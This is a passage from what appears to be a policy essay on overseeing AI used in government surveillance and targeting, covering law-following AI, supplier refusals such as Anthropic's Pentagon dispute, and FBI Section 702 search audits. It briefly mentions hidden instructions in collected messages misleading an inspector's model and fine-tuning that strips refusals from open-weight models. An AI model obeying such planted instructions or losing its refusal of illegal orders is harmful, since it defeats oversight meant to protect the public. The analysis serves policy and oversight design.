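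Caputo states that the whole argument depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of what the government does. If it grows at the same rate, the new files and audits only add paperwork. In the worked example the condition fails, because the number of human reviewers grows as fast as the number of searches. It would hold if people checked only a fixed sample of a reviewing model's work, but then they would have to trust the model with the rest.

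If the agency and its inspector use the same model, or two trained in similar ways, the inspector's model may miss the agency model's mistakes. A message the agency has collected could also contain hidden instructions that mislead the inspector's model. Inspectors can reduce these risks by using a model from a different supplier and planting known errors to test whether it catches them.

Caputo writes mainly about agencies that regulate and pay benefits, whose decisions leave a record that the people affected can challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind most of this court review, exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking process and excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime from court review. The method could still work for surveillance and targeting, but Congress would have to give somebody the right to use it.

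Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that AI strengthens whoever uses it, so democracies should use it to spread power. On that view, a committee or inspector needs a model under its own control, and a company that sells targeting software shouldn't also supply the software that audits it.

### Limits inside the model

In the past, a government that wanted to do something illegal needed people to carry it out, and some of them refused. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls this possibility of refusal an implicit guardrail and warns that automation will remove it. Most soldiers would disobey a direct order to fire on civilians, but a machine would carry it out unless somebody had built it to refuse.

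In the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the user insists. They worry most about "AI henchmen", agents that would be loyal to their user and indifferent to the law. They think the requirement matters most in government, where an illegal order can do the most harm, and that the state should not be allowed to use agents that don't meet this requirement.

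The two main ways to limit a system are to train the model to refuse, which covers situations nobody foresaw but works less predictably, and to put a fixed rule into the software around the model. Such a rule could, for example, stop the model from opening a database without a valid approval number. The FBI's search tool already has a fixed rule. Since 2024 the law has mostly forbidden searches of Section 702 data that look only for evidence of ordinary crimes, and the tool blocks a search if the user selects that purpose. If a lawyer approves an exception, technical staff run the search and pass on the results.

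A fixed rule of this kind could have held up the Minab target. The software would have kept any target with old data off the strike list until someone had looked at a new image, instead of showing a warning that staff could ignore. Such rules can also fail. According to WRAL's *NSA watchdog finds 'concerns' with searches of Americans' communications*, an NSA search tool did not automatically block certain searches that used identifiers known to belong to Americans.

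A model can only apply the law to the facts it has. An official who says a judge has approved a search may be lying, as the FBI employee who used the wrong label was, so the model would need to check the claim against the court's own records.

The harder problem is deciding what the law is. Judges still disagree about whether the FBI needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans, and an agency's own lawyers will choose which view its model follows. In 2006 a law-following system would have collected the phone records because the programme had a valid court order, though it might have flagged the unapproved numbers on the NSA's alert list. Limits of this kind therefore work best against plain violations and do little about secret programmes that officials have already declared legal.

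An agency can also remove the limits. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of extra training removes the refusals from a model whose weights anyone can download. The proposal by O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore depends on a statute and on someone outside the agency testing the version it uses.

### When a supplier refuses

Companies can also set limits through their contracts, and sometimes enforce those limits quickly. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened an inquiry and cut off the services involved on 25 September, 50 days after the story, which is faster than any court or legislature has moved in this area.

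The case also shows the weaknesses of relying on suppliers. Unit 8200 had been using the system since 2022, and Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed it. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

American agencies have also found replacements for suppliers that refused. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. The NSA collected call records from other companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let its contract lapse the next year. Other firms took over the work. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025 and by December was supplying the model behind the Pentagon's GenAI.mil.

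Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest test so far of refusals by suppliers. The company kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government punished it for doing so. The limits did not prevent either use, because the Pentagon could still turn to other suppliers. The lawsuits that followed were about the company's rights.

The refusal did have two smaller effects. It delayed the Pentagon, because Claude was hard to replace, though refusals have less effect as other models catch up. It also let the public and Congress learn what the dispute was about, and Senator Slotkin's bill to write similar limits into law followed within weeks. People can learn the military's plans for AI much earlier from an open dispute with a supplier than from a leak.

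Anthropic put limits on Claude both in its contract and through training. A supplier that can't see into classified networks won't know when the military breaks a contract term, but a trained refusal works without anyone watching. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, treated Claude's refusals as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company. If the ruling stands, suppliers will have a strong incentive to train models that don't refuse.

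Many people, and not only in the Pentagon, would object to letting a supplier limit how the government uses its models. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers and can't remove them. A company could block a lawful operation that an elected government had good reason to order, and it could drop its limits whenever they became expensive, as Google did. But any business may decline to sell something, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The objection is strongest against limits that go beyond the law. It is much weaker against a model that refuses only illegal orders, which would be compatible even with an "any lawful use" contract. The Pentagon and its supplier could still disagree about what is lawful, and at present the Pentagon would settle the question.

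### Making somebody act

None of this helps if no one acts on the findings. In the field study that Bullock and colleagues cite, tax officials had a machine that accurately identified fraudulent firms but no process for dealing with them. Similarly, the FBI's overseers knew about the improper searches for years before the default changed, which happened only after a court and the Justice Department's leaders ordered it.

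Consequences for individuals have been mild. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI considered more than 800 cases of improper searching and found negligence in six. Those six employees lost access to the data until they retrained. Most of the others had made honest mistakes, so this may well be fair. Yet some FBI staff talk of "FISA jail", and several officials told the inspector general they feared that agents were avoiding searches they ought to make. None of the interviewees who run searches said they held back themselves. If the officials are right, close monitoring leads to missed threats. A fixed legal limit would mostly avoid this problem because staff couldn't break it by accident.

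An agency can also weaken its own monitors. By 2025 the FBI's audit unit for national security had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen jobs vacant. The government froze hiring that January, and the FBI then moved the unit under another division and abolished its director's post. The FBI also declined to keep a record of the requests for sensitive searches that its deputy director turned down, saying this would take extra resources. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. The legal duty to review every search for information about an American ended on 20 April 2026. The inspector general had urged the Justice Department to continue the reviews even after the requirement ended.

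Congress could make the consequence of too many breaches automatic instead of leaving it to officials. For example, the search tool could stop working for Americans' names whenever confirmed breaches passed 3 percent of searches in a week, and start again only when a judge agreed. At 70,000 searches a week and a normal breach rate of 1.4 percent, chance would move the weekly total of 980 by only about 30 either way, so a jump to the 3 percent limit of 2,100 would mean that something had gone wrong. The agency would then have a reason to fix the problem quickly, but also to argue about what counts as a breach, so the outside inspector would have to decide that.
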